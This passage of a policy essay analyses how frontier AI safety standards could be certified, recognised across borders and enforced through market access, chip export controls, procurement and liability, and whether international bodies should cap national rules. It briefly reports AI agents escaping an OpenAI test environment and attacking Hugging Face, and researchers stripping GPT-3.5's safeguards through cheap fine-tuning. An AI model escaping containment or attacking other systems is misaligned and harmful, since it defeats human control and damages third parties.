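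The certifier had checked procedures, as a 42001 auditor does, and the procedures looked fine. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits or test products, though they had to act on signs that something was wrong. EU law now requires unannounced visits at least once every five years. American regulators didn't rely on European certificates. They had inspected PIP's factory in 2000 over a different type of implant and warned the company about serious manufacturing faults.

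A respected government regulator, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), failed to check the Boeing 737 MAX adequately. It approved the aircraft in 2017 after leaving much of the detailed checking to Boeing employees, and other countries largely accepted its approval. The aircraft had new software, MCAS, that could push the nose down if a single sensor gave a wrong reading. Boeing had made MCAS considerably more powerful during development, and an international panel of regulators later found that the FAA hadn't had complete information about it. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

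Regulators in Europe, Canada and China then reviewed the redesigned aircraft themselves instead of relying on the FAA. The European regulator made its own test flights and cleared the aircraft in January 2021, two months after the FAA. China's regulator cleared it in December 2021.

Countries should sometimes rely on each other's tests. Aviation regulators rely on each other's approvals because they couldn't manage if each had to approve every aircraft from scratch, and aviation is still very safe. But when every country relies on one approval, one regulator's mistake affects them all at once. This risk is greater for frontier AI than for aviation, because so few governments can test a model at all. A country that accepts foreign results could reduce the risk with little extra work by repeating a small sample of the tests itself, without telling the developer which ones.

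### When the model changes after the test

ISO's general rules for laboratories require a test report to state that its results apply only to the items tested. A crash-tested car stays much the same for years, so its report stays useful. But a developer may update an AI model every few weeks by retraining it, rewriting its standing instructions, connecting it to new tools or loosening the filters that block dangerous requests.

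Small changes to a model can greatly affect its safety. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed many of the safeguards in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it further on just ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. A certificate that accurately described the original model would have been misleading about the retrained one.

The tested model may also have differed from the released one from the start. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in a popular public ranking, where it came second. Meta had tuned that version for conversation and labelled it experimental. The downloadable version later ranked far lower. Meta broke no law, but a regulator that had relied on the ranking would have judged a different model from the one people could download.

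A certificate for a model should therefore identify the exact version, along with the filters and tools that testers had switched on. Identifying the weights is easy, because software can compute a digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters them. But the fingerprint won't reveal changes to the filters, so the developer would have to report them or let inspectors look for them.

The statute would also have to specify which changes to a model end its certificate. If every change did, developers would put off fixing security holes to avoid another 60 days of testing, but if none did, they could get a cautious version certified and then sell a riskier one. The EU's AI Act requires a new assessment of high-risk systems after a "substantial modification". For frontier models, a legislature could require full testing after retraining or the addition of a major new tool, and a short repeat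 of the most important tests after smaller changes. A 42001 certificate avoids this problem only because it doesn't cover a particular model, so it can stay valid for three years while the company replaces its models several times.

### What the test case's certificate is worth abroad

Suppose an accredited laboratory in the developer's home country has tested the model for 30 days under the international standard, and the developer wants to release it in the country with the 60-day statute.

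Without a recognition agreement, the certificate can count for at most 30 of the 60 days of testing required. The regulator should consider it seriously if Article 6 applies, and should give credit for the tests if it is satisfied with the laboratory and its methods. But the regulator can't reasonably be expected to treat 30 days of testing as equivalent to 60. The developer has to complete another 30 days, or all 60 if the regulator has good reason to doubt the first results. The developer should also expect questions about whether the laboratory was independent, since the statute requires independent testing.

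Under the usual kind of agreement, the developer's home laboratory could do the remaining 30 days of testing and the regulator would have to accept its results, which would save the developer trouble but no time. The developer could release on day 31 only under an agreement like the one between Australia and New Zealand, and only if the country's own law gave effect to it. A legislature that wants to keep its 60-day testing period should therefore check whether a proposed agreement recognises the other country's testers or its rules.

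If the developer has retrained the model since the tests, the certificate may not count even under the most generous agreement, because nobody has tested the version the developer wants to release. A developer that holds only an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate hasn't started on the 60 days.

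## What could enforce a frontier AI standard against an unwilling state or developer?

A certificate matters to an unwilling developer only if the developer loses something by not having one. Governments are best placed to penalize developers without one, because they can close their markets and a few of them can cut off advanced chips. A coalition of large markets could probably make most commercial developers test their models, but it would have much less power over a developer that gives its model away. Nobody has a reliable way to force the United States or China to regulate.

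### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, set out the most detailed plan for enforcement. They want governments to found an International AI Organization (IAIO), which would certify countries and leave companies to national regulators. It would cover all AI except systems that states build for their armed forces, intelligence services and similar work. The plan has five steps:

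1. Countries with advanced AI industries set up regulators and help other countries do the same.
2. A group of these countries founds the IAIO, which writes minimum standards together with the national regulators.
3. Each country puts the standards into its own law. In one version, it licenses large models, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips.
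4. The IAIO checks whether the country has passed the right laws and can enforce them, much as auditors do in aviation, and certifies it if so.
5. Members ban imports of products that rely on AI from uncertified countries. They can also stop exporting chips and other inputs to those countries.

Banning trade with uncertified countries is expensive, and each member would rather leave it to the others. Trager and colleagues would therefore revoke the certificate of any member that kept trading with an uncertified country. They admit that this could speed up a collapse of the system, because if one large market left, others might follow.

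Governments may also worry that foreign inspectors will learn their companies' secrets. Under the plan, national regulators inspect the companies and the IAIO inspects only the regulators, unless a country without a capable regulator asks it to do more. This addresses the worry well for inspections but less well for writing the standards. To set a sensible computing threshold, for example, the IAIO might need to know how efficient the newest training methods are. Trager and colleagues suggest confidentiality rules like those that let nuclear inspectors use national intelligence, but they expect some governments to withhold information anyway.

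Powerful countries also disagree about what AI rules should achieve. The plan would reserve board seats for the countries with the most advanced AI industries. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a shorter summary by Trager, Kreps and Harack, suggests starting with a few major players. A small group could agree faster, but outsiders would have less reason to see its rules as legitimate.

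As evidence that such regimes work, Trager and colleagues point out that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. Aircraft also became far safer for other reasons, so the decline is weak evidence of ICAO's contribution. Trager and colleagues also cite better evidence, a 2022 review of research on treaties by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, which found that most treaties had failed to produce their intended effects and that enforcement was the one design choice likely to help.

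The import ban is the hardest part to apply as written, because it would cover any AI involved in developing a product. A customs officer can't tell whether an uncertified model helped to design a car. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer ran into the same problem. Its members banned trade in ozone-destroying chemicals with countries outside the treaty, but in 1993 they decided that it wasn't feasible to ban products made with the chemicals that no longer contained them. An AI treaty would do better to restrict access to the models themselves. (Trager and colleagues expect WTO exceptions for safety and security to allow the bans, though WTO panels have set limits on the security exception.)

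### The levers and who holds them

| Lever | Who holds it | Whom it reaches | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market access | Governments of large markets | Developers that sell there | Customers need the model more than the developer needs them |
| Chip exports | Mainly the United States | Companies abroad that train or run large models | Smuggling and Chinese-made chips |
| Cloud access | Data centre owners and their governments | Developers that rent computing power | Hidden customers; developers with their own data centres |
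| Public procurement | Government buyers | Developers that want public contracts | Agencies make exceptions for the model they want |
| Liability and insurance | Courts, legislatures and insurers | Developers with assets that a court can seize | The cause is hard to prove, or the damage is too large to pay for |
| Expulsion from an industry body | The other members | Members only | A company can do business without belonging |

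### Closing a market

A single country's regulator can sometimes change a developer's behaviour. At the end of March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country. It restored the service four weeks later, after adding privacy information, an age check and a way to object to the use of personal data in training. These changes cost OpenAI little, so the episode doesn't show that Italy could have imposed two months of testing.

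The EU now has stronger powers over general-purpose models. Under the AI Act, the Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

In October 2026 Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr proposed in a Project Syndicate article that middle powers pool their markets (summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety*, 2026). Developers would get access only if they met agreed safety requirements, including compulsory testing before release and independent audits. Possible members include the EU countries, India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil and South Africa. Members would also share testing facilities and an incident-reporting system. LaForge and Orr want them to agree a common agenda before the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

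No commercial developer could easily give up the combined market of the EU, India and Japan. But India and Japan hadn't signed even the non-binding Call led by Finland and Norway when it appeared in September. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) still describes the Call as a possible sign that middle powers are learning to coordinate. Military customers would probably stay outside the scheme. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that middle powers' AI laws often exempt defence and national security.

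Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argues in an interview with 80,000 Hours that middle powers would do better to make themselves hard to replace in the AI supply chain than to close their markets. Several European countries, South Korea and Japan can already do this. He thinks a country that shuts out American models gives up an arrangement that benefits both sides. His argument is strongest for a country acting alone. A large coalition could demand tests without intending to keep any developer out for long, but only if developers believed it would shut them out if they refused.

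### When the threat works

Invented numbers show how much depends on the size of the coalition. Suppose a government would pay a cost *c* to comply with a standard. If it refuses, other countries exclude it with probability *p*, and exclusion costs it *L*. If it considers only these costs, it complies when

*c* < *p* × *L*

With *c* = 2 and *L* = 10, the government complies if the chance of exclusion is above 0.2. If a smaller coalition can impose a loss of only 3, the chance must be above 0.67. The same calculation applies to a developer deciding whether to run a test.

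The chance of exclusion can't be higher than the chance of getting caught. If inspectors detect half of all violations, *p* is at most 0.5, even if the coalition punishes every violation it finds. The large coalition can still succeed, because 0.5 × 10 is 5, which is more than 2, but the small one fails because 0.5 × 3 is 1.5.

The coalition must also want to carry out its threat. Suppose excluding the country is worth 5 to the members, because they avoid unsafe models and other countries take their next threat seriously. They must weigh that benefit against whatever they lose by excluding it.

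| Situation | Cost to the excluding states | Net result | Is the threat credible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A certified model is almost as good | 1 | +4 | Yes |
| No good substitute exists | 4 | +1 | Barely |
| No good substitute exists, and the country retaliates with tariffs that cost 3 | 7 | −2 | No |

In the last case the country can expect the members to back down, so *p* falls towards zero and the size of *L* no longer matters. Such retaliation is realistic, since in 2025 the United States threatened tariffs and port fees against supporters of a carbon price on shipping.

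Even a credible coalition can fail if its members gain by cheating. Suppose ten members equally share the cost of 4 and the benefit of 5 in the second row. A member that secretly keeps buying the banned models saves its 0.4 share of the cost. Its purchases weaken the exclusion by a tenth, which reduces the total benefit by 0.5, but its own share of that loss is only 0.05, so it gains 0.35. Trager and colleagues' rule would prevent this if losing its certificate cost the member more than 0.35 and the other members were willing to revoke it.

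Governments can't measure these quantities so precisely, but the calculation suggests how to design a sanction. A coalition is more likely to succeed if its tests are cheap and it excludes one developer at a time while that developer's rivals remain available. Its least credible threat would be to exclude every American model at once.

### Chips and rented computing power

Export controls on chips can do more damage than closing a market, because training a frontier model takes a great deal of computing power. The United States has the most control over the chip supply. It already required licences to export advanced chips to about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), and to sell them anywhere to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries.

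Chinese companies could still rent the chips from data centres elsewhere. The Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS, issued a rule in November 2026 to close this gap (BIS, 2026). The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), and the public can comment until January.

A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere will give a company from China or another restricted country more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At typical efficiency, those chips would take roughly ten years to perform the 10^26 operations at which California's heaviest duties begin. The rule therefore covers customers too small to train a frontier model by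 themselves.

The rule is also hard to evade through intermediaries. It covers a customer that trains or supplies models for a Chinese company, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. Suppliers can't avoid the rule by not asking, because "knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). The rule can even apply to chips already installed in a data centre if the owner starts renting them to a restricted customer, which National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes as new regulatory ground.

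None of these restrictions requires anybody to test a model. A Chinese developer with an excellent safety record faces the same restrictions as a reckless one. *L* therefore drops out of the calculation, because the developer can't avoid the loss by complying. To enforce a standard with chips, the United States would have to offer licences to developers that met it. BIS considers applications case by case, so it could probably take testing into account, but it would give up some of the control that the rule is meant to provide.

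American developers can buy the same chips at home without a licence, but the government can still restrict them by putting their models under export controls, as it did to Anthropic in June. TechCentral reports that the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, called the order "a standing policy tool" that the government could use against any company that became inconvenient. The order was effective, but Anthropic had broken no published standard.

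The November rule also gives Washington influence over the middle powers. It requires licences for shipments to Brazil, Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, although companies with American headquarters are largely exempt. The Commerce Department could impose import restrictions on a country that tolerates evasion. Brazil, a possible member of LaForge and Orr's coalition, would therefore need American permission for some of the chips in its data centres while it threatened to exclude American models.

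### Government contracts, lawsuits and insurance

A government can put safety conditions in its contracts without creating a new regulator. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's principles on truthfulness and political neutrality. A government could require 30 days of testing in the same way.

Under the WTO's procurement agreement, parties must, where appropriate, base their technical requirements on international standards, for services as well as goods. But the agreement binds only the governments that joined it, which don't include China, and covers only the purchases that each of them listed.

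Brookings suggests that middle powers combine their purchasing through binding, reciprocal commitments, especially in fields such as health care, transport and telecommunications. The proposal is meant to reduce dependence on the two superpowers, but the same commitments could require a safety certificate. Government contracts are probably a good way to reward a developer that already wants to comply, but a developer with hundreds of millions of private customers can do without them.

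Courts can make a developer pay after its model causes harm. Trager and colleagues warn of serious gaps in American law, where victims may struggle even to establish that they have the right to sue. The group wants new statutes to set penalties for irresponsible releases. The EU has gone further with a new product liability directive, which treats software, including AI, as a product and which member states must apply by 9 December 2026. If the developer is outside the EU, a victim can often sue the importer or the developer's European representative.

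Under the new directive, a court must also presume that a product was defective if it didn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage the victim suffered. A 30-day standard would trigger this presumption if a statute made it compulsory, but not if it stayed voluntary. The victim would normally still have to show that the defect caused the harm, which could be very hard after, say, a cyberattack in which a model was one of several tools.

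Insurers could require a certificate before they cover a developer. This works well where the law makes insurance compulsory. Large oil tankers, for example, must carry proof of insurance against spills, and a port can turn them away without it. Neither the EU's AI Act nor the frontier laws of California and New York require developers to carry insurance, and a rich developer can go without it. No insurer could cover the worst outcomes that frontier laws try to prevent, so liability and insurance discourage ordinary accidents more than catastrophes.

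### Throwing a company out

Expelling a developer from an industry body is the weakest way to enforce a standard unless something else depends on membership. FINRA can put a broker out of business by expelling it, because US law requires most brokers to be members. No law requires AI developers to join a similar body. TechCentral describes xAI as the only major frontier developer outside the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety group, and not being a member hasn't kept xAI out of the market.

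The planned Standards Authority could matter more if cloud companies agreed to refuse service to any developer it expelled, but that agreement would carry an antitrust risk in the United States. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a manufacturer complained that the American Gas Association had refused to approve its burner and that gas companies wouldn't supply gas for unapproved ones. The Supreme Court let the antitrust claim go ahead. Google is both a founder of the planned Authority and a large cloud company, so a smaller developer that was expelled would have a similar complaint. A statute requiring cloud companies to refuse service would be much safer legally than a private agreement.

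### Published weights and Chinese developers

Closing a market puts little pressure on a developer that publishes its model's weights. Italy's regulator acted against the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025, and its app disappeared from Italian app stores. Anyone in Italy could still download the weights or use a copy hosted by another company.

Governments can forbid local businesses and cloud companies from offering an untested open model, and the EU's AI Act already applies its systemic-risk duties to open models as well as closed ones. A ban would reduce the model's use, but it wouldn't stop a criminal with a private copy. For open models, a testing rule can be fully enforced only before publication, and the developer's own government is the only one in a good position to do that.

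For Chinese developers, the enforcer would be the Chinese government. According to TechCentral, Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, has published the company's latest model and argues that broad access makes AI more secure than technological barriers do. Chinese officials may disagree. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, reports that the government has sent officials from its internet regulator and its economic planning agency to the leading companies to discuss limits on releasing the most advanced models. If China adopted such limits for its own reasons, they would restrain Chinese developers more than any foreign sanction would.

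### What the United States and China have agreed

During Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, the two presidents agreed to hold talks between their governments on AI (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)). In September they announced a regular dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. Washington's text, quoted in ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while Beijing's uses "AI" instead of "Super Intelligence".

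In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). This is the closest the dialogue has come to a testing standard, but sharing practices doesn't oblige either country to adopt them.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new chip rule took effect. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported that Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety and that China's foreign and commerce ministries had already objected to the rule (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Trump opposed global regulation of AI at the same summit (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The two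 governments had promised an exchange by November, but by early December neither appeared to have announced a formal session.

The incident channel may receive few reports. Delo points out that no US federal law requires developers to report safety incidents to the government. The White House accord doesn't fill this gap, because it gives no public authority the power to receive reports or punish anyone (Görgen 2026, *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*). In China, many of the best technical experts work at private institutes that can't demand access to companies' models.

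The Carnegie Endowment (2026) rejects trading chips for safety commitments, a deal that some people hope the United States will make. It notes that talks in Geneva in 2024 achieved little. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent diplomats who wanted export controls lifted. A Chinese commentator quoted by Asia Times also expects Washington to refuse any compromise on those controls.

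Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks stronger chip controls would help the United States negotiate a treaty. They could help only if American negotiators were prepared to relax them in return. If the United States follows Carnegie's advice, the controls may slow Chinese developers but will give Beijing no reason to accept a testing standard.

### What inspectors must be able to check

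A sanction is unfair if the accused can't show that it complied. To check a developer's compliance, inspectors need to know which version of the model is on sale, which tests it was given and whether another laboratory gets the same result. After the joint tests by Singapore and South Korea, a coalition can't assume that laboratories' results will match, so it would have to agree on the test system before it banned anything.

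Judging a country is harder. Inspectors can read its statute quickly, but they also need evidence that its regulator has staff, examines models and sometimes refuses to approve one. The number of reported incidents is a poor measure, because a country with honest reporting will look more dangerous than one that hides its accidents. The country should also see the evidence against it, have a chance to reply and know exactly what it must do to end the sanction.

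Secret training is the hardest thing to check for. Trager and colleagues suggest a register that gives each AI chip a unique number, and checks that a developer trained its model on the hardware it declared. Such checks don't yet seem good enough to verify an agreement to stop development. Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, which assessed AI risks for the US government, said in an interview with Shapira, *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, that the technology to confirm a Chinese halt with confidence doesn't exist.

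Checking compliance with a testing standard requires much less information. Once a model is on sale, a foreign regulator can buy access and repeat the tests without knowing anything about the data centre where it was trained. This can't prove that the developer ran its own tests before release, but a large difference between the developer's published results and the regulator's would be a fair reason to investigate.

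### The test case with sanctions

If the country with the 60-day statute joins the IAIO, and the IAIO adopts the 30-day standard as a minimum, the country keeps its certificate because its law is stricter. Under Trager and colleagues' plan, members must shut out AI from uncertified countries but don't have to admit every model from a certified one, so the developer must still wait 60 days.

The developer might release on day 31 anyway. If it sells access through an API, the regulator's penalties work only if the country's market is large enough. If waiting the extra 30 days would cost the developer 2 and the market is worth only 1 to it, it may leave. If it publishes the weights on day 31, any penalty will come too late to stop people from copying them.

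## Should standards bodies be able to limit stricter national rules?

Most arguments for an international AI standard support only a minimum, which countries could exceed. Dangerous models cross borders, and countries may compete by loosening their rules, but a minimum deals with both problems. Conflicting tests and a shortage of testers are better reasons to limit how strict national rules can be, though common test methods would solve much of both. The most persuasive argument for a limit is political, because some governments may accept a decent minimum only if they also get a maximum.

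Letting standards bodies limit stricter national rules on frontier AI would be premature. Nobody yet knows how much testing is enough, and the companies being tested have a lot of influence over the standards.

### What a ceiling could achieve

People in one country can use a model released in another, so a government can put its neighbours at risk by testing too little, but usually not by testing more than they do. If the country in the test case keeps its 60 days, other countries are no less safe than if it had chosen 30.

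Strict national testing rules can sometimes weaken security. A government might demand a copy of a model's weights for its tests and then fail to protect it from theft. A long wait could also keep a useful model from people who defend computer systems. The EU's cybersecurity agency got access to Anthropic's Mythos in September to find and fix weaknesses in EU systems, according to Diario Córdoba's *Europa ve "poco realista" la propuesta de Anthropic de un acuerdo global* (2026). If a country delayed such a model, attackers could use that country's unrepaired systems to reach systems in other countries. These risks justify security rules for testers and early access for defenders, but they don't require a general limit on testing.

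Competition between countries is also a reason to set minimum international standards, but not maximum ones. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that commercial pressure could cause a race to the bottom among AI companies. Governments could compete in the same way, for example by shortening their testing periods to attract data centres. A minimum standard would stop this, but a maximum would still let governments weaken their rules.

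The burden of separate tests is a more serious argument for such limits. If 20 countries each required their own 30-day test, a developer would need 600 days to complete them one after another. It could run them all at once, but it would then have to support 20 teams of testers, which a small developer could hardly afford. However, countries can avoid most of this burden by using the same methods and accepting results from each other's laboratories. A country that wants 60 days of testing would then add 30 days to the shared test, and the extra delay would affect only its own market.

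Some rules contradict each other. An expert interviewed by Roberts and Ziosi pointed out that a standard based on the American "four-fifths rule" for fairness would be illegal to use in Britain. Under that rule, if an employer selects 50% of male applicants, selecting fewer than 40% of female applicants may indicate discrimination. An international ceiling could remove this conflict only by overriding British equality law, and easier compliance is a weak reason to do that.

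The best practical argument for a ceiling on national rules is that testing expertise is scarce. Suppose the world has one good laboratory, with 360 days of testing time a year. It can test twelve models for 30 days each, or six models for 60. If one country insists on 60 days, the laboratory may have no time for some models that other countries want tested. But it could guarantee 30 days per model and let the stricter country keep its 60-day rule, provided that country pays for extra staff or does the remaining testing itself.

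The political argument for a ceiling on national rules is harder to answer. A government with large AI companies may see little point in accepting a binding minimum if other countries can still add to it. Suppose one country requires 60 days of testing, nine require none, and all ten could agree on exactly 30. The strict country would lose 30 days of testing but gain protection from models that companies in the other nine can now release untested. That might well be a good deal, but a legislature that accepts it should insist that the ceiling expire after a few years and cover only the risks the standard tests for.

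### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Standards committees have to settle disagreements on technical grounds, and many of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees doubted that this suits questions of value. For example, one ISO/IEC report on AI bias treats it as a special case of inaccuracy and doesn't directly address fairness. Similarly, a committee could study how quickly testers stop finding new faults in a model, but it has no special competence to decide how many undiscovered faults the public should accept.

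Supporters of a ceiling can reply that parliaments often delegate such decisions, and that a parliament that approves a treaty has agreed to its limits. The reply is fair if the parliament can later take the power back. But members who vote for a ceiling today can't know what models will be able to do in five years, and a floor leaves their successors free to respond with stricter rules.

### Who sits on the committees

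Participation in AI standards is formally broad, but taking part effectively is much harder. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees called it the most diverse standards process they had worked in, while another estimated that a newcomer needs over 18 months to become comfortable with the procedures. Richer countries send larger delegations, while members from the Global South often abstain.

Companies can also afford to send people who work on little besides standards. One interviewee contrasted well-paid experts who spend 80 hours a week on standards for Big Tech with civil society experts who struggle to find five. Some interviewees said that because each country has one vote, a multinational can influence several votes by placing staff on several national committees.

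Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against business lobbying, found a similar imbalance in Europe in January 2025. Of the 143 members it counted on JTC 21, the committee writing standards for the EU's AI Act, 55% came from companies or consultancies and about 9% from civil society. These figures don't measure how much influence each group had on the standards.

*The New Global Rulers* (2011), by Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli, examines who wins in international standard-setting, partly through surveys of companies in Europe and the United States. It found that technical skill and economic power weren't enough in ISO and IEC. Companies did best if they heard about proposals early and their country could present a single position. European companies had this advantage because their national standards systems are centralised, while American companies had to work through many competing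 organisations. In AI, American companies may partly make up for this by placing experts on other countries' committees.

A private committee's vote can matter a great deal if governments routinely copy its standards into law. Many US states and cities did this with the National Electrical Code. In 1980, the code was about to allow plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires. Makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote against the change, which failed by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the steel companies weren't immune from an antitrust claim over recruiting those voters.

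Companies also lobby legislatures, so keeping rules national doesn't prevent capture. But when companies weaken an international standard, the effect is wider if the standard is a ceiling, because no country can then set stricter rules, as it could if the standard were only a floor.

Keeping AI companies out would be a mistake, because they know their own models best. But Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that OpenAI and several other advanced AI companies were largely absent from the traditional standards committees. Those committees may therefore be open to influence from big companies without getting much of the expertise that would justify it.

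### One mistake in every country

Suppose a dangerous fault has a 20% chance of escaping any one country's tests. If three countries test independently, the chance that all three miss it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If all three rely on one shared test, the chance stays at 20%. The real difference would be smaller, because testers use similar methods and tend to miss the same things. The extra tests help other countries only if they learn the results.

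A standard can also leave out a kind of danger. In July 2026 about 1,200 AI agents escaped from a test environment at OpenAI, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. A standard on testing before release wouldn't necessarily have covered that model. Stijn Huijts, a competition lawyer, argues that the EU's AI Act generally doesn't cover internal research models either. If the standard had been a ceiling for all frontier safety rules, no country could have added its own rules for these models.

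With a common standard, the standards body can correct a mistake for everyone at once. That is a strong argument if it works quickly, but an ISO standard can take three years. If the international standard sets only a minimum, a country can adopt stricter rules in the meantime.

Differences between national rules can also show which rules work. If the country with the 60-day statute published the faults its testers found after day 30, other governments could judge whether the extra month was worthwhile. If several years of tests found almost nothing after day 30, the case for a 30-day ceiling would be much stronger. Nobody would learn much from the longer period if the country didn't publish its results.

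American law on car emissions offers a compromise. Since 1967 it has generally barred states from setting their own standards for new cars, but let California seek permission for stricter ones. Other states have been able to copy California's rules since 1977, so carmakers face two sets of standards instead of 50. An AI treaty could similarly offer a 30-day and a 60-day version of the same test. The stricter option would need protection from being revoked, however, as Congress did with three of California's permissions in 2025.

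### Why the traditional bodies should leave the frontier to others

Roberts and Ziosi argue for keeping ISO and similar bodies to settled problems mainly because these bodies need consensus, and experts don't agree on the newest questions. The slow pace of standard-setting makes this worse. Even ISO's faster procedures, including one that lets outside organisations submit their own specifications, are slow compared with AI development, and they allow less scrutiny of what companies submit. Wider participation can add further delay because some newcomers reopen questions the committee had nearly settled.

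Roberts and Ziosi considered replacing the traditional standards bodies, as happened with the internet, where newer groups of engineers succeeded after ISO's standards found little support. But internet companies needed common standards for their products to connect, whereas AI models work without a common safety standard, so AI companies have less reason to write a demanding one unless someone pressures them. Roberts and Ziosi think ISO's links with governments and certifiers can help supply that pressure.

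They therefore want ISO to write general standards on procedures and management, while AI safety institutes and industry groups supply detailed tests that can change quickly. This division of work is sensible, but the evidence for it has limits. The study was about fairness in language models, and judging fairness depends more on values than testing whether a model helps with cyberattacks. Some interviewees also stood to benefit if their own organisation wrote the standards, which is partly why Roberts and Ziosi interviewed people who use standards or write competing ones as well.

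Their conclusion is a strong argument against letting ISO standards limit how strict national rules can be. If countries could require nothing beyond a standard that covers only settled problems, no government could make the newest tests compulsory.

### Five unresolved questions about an American body

*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in July 2026, supports in principle the FINRA-style body proposed by Hassabis but raises five unresolved questions about it. Two of the paper's three authors were senior AI officials at the National Security Agency and the National Institute of Standards and Technology. All five questions would be more serious if the body could limit other countries' laws, even though its speed and specialisation might make it seem a better candidate to do so.

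| Question | The problem they describe | Why it matters more with a ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Companies would pay for the body that judges them, much as bond issuers paid rating agencies before the 2008 crisis | Influence over one board could limit every country's rules |
| National security | Its findings could help attackers, and spies would want its access to unreleased models | Legislatures might have to accept a limit without seeing the evidence for it |
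| Legitimacy | Allies may distrust an American body funded by industry, and the public also worries about jobs, privacy and inequality | Foreign voters would have no say in the limit |
| Access and talent | Companies decide what testers see, and they employ much of the available expertise | The limit might rest on incomplete tests |
| Measurement | There is no settled science of testing frontier models, which also change after a test | Nobody could show that the permitted amount of testing was enough |

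On independence, they point out that critics still worry about conflicts of interest among FINRA's public governors, even though these must outnumber the industry governors. They also want companies to fund shared testing tools, but only money from outside the industry to pay for writing the specifications. That would help, but somebody has to provide that money, and the US government spends little even on its own centre.

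They treat the five questions as requirements for a good design and don't see them as reasons to delay. That is reasonable for a body that tests models and publishes advice. Measurement is the hardest problem for a ceiling on national rules, because new board rules or a bigger budget can't settle how much testing is enough.

### Whether a voluntary body takes the pressure off legislators

A voluntary body can hold back stricter laws even without the legal power to limit them. Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz tested this in experiments with voters, activists and government officials, reported in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019). Even fairly modest voluntary environmental programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek tougher laws. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part.

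This is good evidence that voluntary schemes can change what people ask for, but weaker evidence about what legislatures do, since the experiments measured people's responses and not the passage of laws. The chemical industry's history is less clear. American companies adopted a voluntary safety programme called Responsible Care in 1988, after the Bhopal disaster in India, but Congress still ordered new rules on preventing chemical accidents in 1990.

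In 2000 Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that the programme's members had been improving their environmental performance more slowly than comparable companies outside it. They blamed the lack of penalties for members that did badly. If a voluntary scheme reduces demand for a law without changing what companies do, the public is worse off than it would be without the scheme.

In AI, voluntary arrangements have recently had the opposite effect when they visibly failed. In September, Anthropic decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to Britain's AI Security Institute for testing before release, which added to the pressure to give the institute a statutory basis, according to the law firm Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). The leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI also still want tighter rules, and on 30 November they cited their own voluntary pauses in arguing for them, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI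 Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026). Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, by contrast, says AI companies already have strong reasons to move at a safe pace without anyone coordinating them.

A voluntary body is probably most likely to displace legislation if all the leading companies join and nothing goes visibly wrong for a while. Legislators can guard against this by passing minimum requirements before the body starts work, or by setting a date on which its tests become compulsory.

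### Why rival companies can't simply agree on a standard

Competition law limits what AI companies can agree among themselves, even for the sake of safety. In a September essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei proposed that leading developers coordinate on safety standards and limits to development. He asked the US government for a "narrow waiver" to allow certain conversations about safety.

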